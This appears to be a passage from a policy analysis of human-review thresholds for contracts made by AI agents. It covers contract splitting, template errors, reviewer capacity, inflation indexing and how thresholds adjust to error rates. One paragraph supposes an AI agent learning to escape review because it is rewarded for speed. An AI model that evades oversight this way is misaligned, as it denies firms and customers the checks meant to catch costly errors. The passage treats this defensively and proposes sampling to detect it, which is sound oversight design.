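| New supplier | Check a list of past suppliers | Buy through an existing supplier |

A threshold is harder to avoid if it is based on what a term does rather than how it is worded. For example, the software could calculate the least it would cost the firm to leave the contract after a year, instead of looking for a cancellation clause. That figure would be the same whether the contract had no cancellation clause or a useless one.

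An AI agent might learn to avoid the triggers without anyone telling it to. If its developers reward it for closing deals quickly and review adds two days, the reward favors contracts that escape review. Some of the results would be good, since the agent might choose simpler terms. To detect the bad ones, the firm could send a random sample of the contracts that the software classified as simple to a reviewer who does not know the classification.

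### Splitting one purchase into several contracts

A $600,000 purchase of hospital beds would need review under a $150,000 threshold, but five contracts for $120,000 each would not. A manager might split the order to save time, or an agent might do so because five wards sent separate requests.

Aggregation closes most of this gap if it covers all the firm's agreements with the same supplier and its related companies over a set period. A rolling 12 months works better than a calendar year, because a buyer could avoid a calendar-year threshold by signing half the contracts in December and half in January. When the total passes the threshold, the reviewer should look at the whole group, not just the latest contract.

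A simple total would also catch harmless routine purchases. A hospital that spends $5,000 a week on gloves would pass $150,000 in the 31st week, and every later order would need a review. The hospital could avoid this by restarting the count after a person has reviewed the arrangement, provided the prices and terms stay the same.

Supervisors can check for splitting by looking at how contract values are distributed. If a firm has 40 contracts between $130,000 and $140,000 and 200 between $140,000 and $150,000, someone is probably keeping them below the $150,000 threshold.

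A firm cannot calculate the total of an agent's contracts if it cannot see those made with other firms. Stephen T, another individual respondent to the FSB, warned that agents' activity may look low-risk to each institution but be high-risk in total. He was writing about financial crime, but the same could happen if a company's agent took a $100,000 loan from each of ten lenders on the same day. Only a shared register or reports to a regulator would reveal the $1 million total before the lenders paid out.

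### One flawed template in 10,000 contracts

No sensible threshold for individual contracts can deal with a small error that repeats across many of them. If an insurer's AI system uses one template for 10,000 contracts worth $500 each, and a mistake in the template costs every customer 20% of the contract's value, the total loss is $1 million. But by the formula, reviewing one of these contracts costs $300 and prevents an expected loss of $1. Reviewing all of them would cost $3 million, three times the total loss.

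The solution is to review the template before anyone uses it and to base the calculation on the $5 million that will depend on it. With a 2% chance that the template contains such a mistake and a 50% detection rate, one review prevents an average loss of $10,000. Even a $2,000 specialist review would be well worth it.

Template approval should cover the wording and the permitted range for each blank, such as an excess (the part of a claim the customer pays) between $100 and $500. Software can then check every finished contract against the approved wording and ranges, and stop any that don't match. A second, independent reviewer is more useful for a template than for a single agreement, because a mistake in the template could be repeated in 10,000 contracts.

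Random sampling can find errors that arise after approval, such as the system entering the wrong customer's details. If 2% of contracts have an error, a firm must check 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, it must check 299 for the same chance of finding one. At $300 per check, this would cost $89,700, while the errors would cost customers about $20,000 if each caused a $100 loss. Sampling small contracts therefore makes sense only if the check is cheap. Comparing each sampled contract with the customer's application, at $20 per contract, would reduce the cost to about $6,000.

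Errors can also spread, for example when an agent copies terms from its own earlier agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a cost model for agents. The cheapest policy was to review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from one unreviewed action was about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and almost all actions when the expected harm was 80% of that cost. If errors did not spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest in both cases. The model assumes that reviewers miss nothing, and its results depend heavily on how fast errors spread, but it supports checking some contracts that are too small to justify a review individually.

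### Too few reviewers

A threshold can send people more contracts than they can read properly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. The cases were 125 actions, such as deleting files, by AI agents that write software. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews, the safest policy was to send 64% of the actions for review, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending everything let through 57%. When the reviewer tired after 50 reviews, the safest share to send rose to 72%.

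Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the percentages should not be applied to contracts. But fatigue plausibly does lower detection, in which case the detection rate in the formula depends partly on the threshold. If a regulator halved the threshold, reviewers would have more contracts to check and could start to miss errors in the largest ones too.

A firm should decide how many contracts each reviewer can handle before it decides which ones to send for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. If requests exceed that limit, the firm must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. These measures also give some protection against fraudsters who, as Stephen T warned, could send so many harmless requests that reviewers start approving everything by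 reflex.

Under Lonkar's approach, a firm sets a maximum error rate and a maximum amount of review work in advance, which limits how far it can raise its threshold to shorten a long review queue. If no threshold satisfies both limits, every contract must be reviewed. A lender with too few reviewers would then have to use AI for fewer loans until it hired more.

### Inflation and changing error rates

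After ten years of 3% inflation, a fixed $150,000 threshold would be worth about $112,000 in today's money, so reviewers would be checking contracts once considered too small to justify the cost. If wages and contract values rise together, the formula's threshold rises with them, so indexing the threshold to prices is reasonable.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) already indexes many of its thresholds to inflation, though not those for appraisals. Its stated aim in *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* is to keep them constant in real terms. Under the eCFR's *Threshold indexing*, the thresholds rise with consumer prices every two years from October 2027, or after one year if inflation exceeds 8%. They never fall. The FDIC rounds them to two significant figures, so a $150,000 threshold would become $160,000 after a 5% rise in prices.

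Changes in the technology affect the threshold much more than inflation does. If an update halves an AI system's error rate, the formula's threshold doubles, and a bad update could halve the threshold in a day. A regulator might therefore prefer a threshold that moves with measured error rates.

Kang proposes such a system for AI that writes banks' software. A type of task moves to lighter oversight after at least 20 clean releases in a row, with no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. A single anomaly moves it back to stricter oversight immediately. It is sensible to make loosening harder than tightening, because customers can lose money if oversight tightens too late, which is worse than reviewers spending some extra time on checks.

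Twenty error-free results would be far too few for contracts. A system that makes a serious error in 2% of its contracts has about a two-thirds chance of producing 20 in a row without one. By Lonkar's calculation, a firm needs 149 contracts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and about 2,995 for the same confidence that it is below 0.1%. Even these numbers assume that errors occur independently, which is unlikely when many contracts share a template.

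Poor reviewing can also make a system look safer than it is. If reviewers catch half of the errors, a true error rate of 2% is recorded as 1%. A firm that put 1% into the formula would raise its threshold from $150,000 to $300,000. It should first divide the recorded rate by the share of planted errors its reviewers catch, which gives 2%.

The FSB suggested in its June draft that firms respond to poor results by increasing human oversight or limiting the AI system to lower-risk work until the concerns ease. It also preferred that firms define acceptable performance before seeing the results. A regulator could make this a condition of using a high threshold by requiring the firm to state in advance which error rate would lower the threshold and by how much. Managers would then have less room to explain away a bad month.
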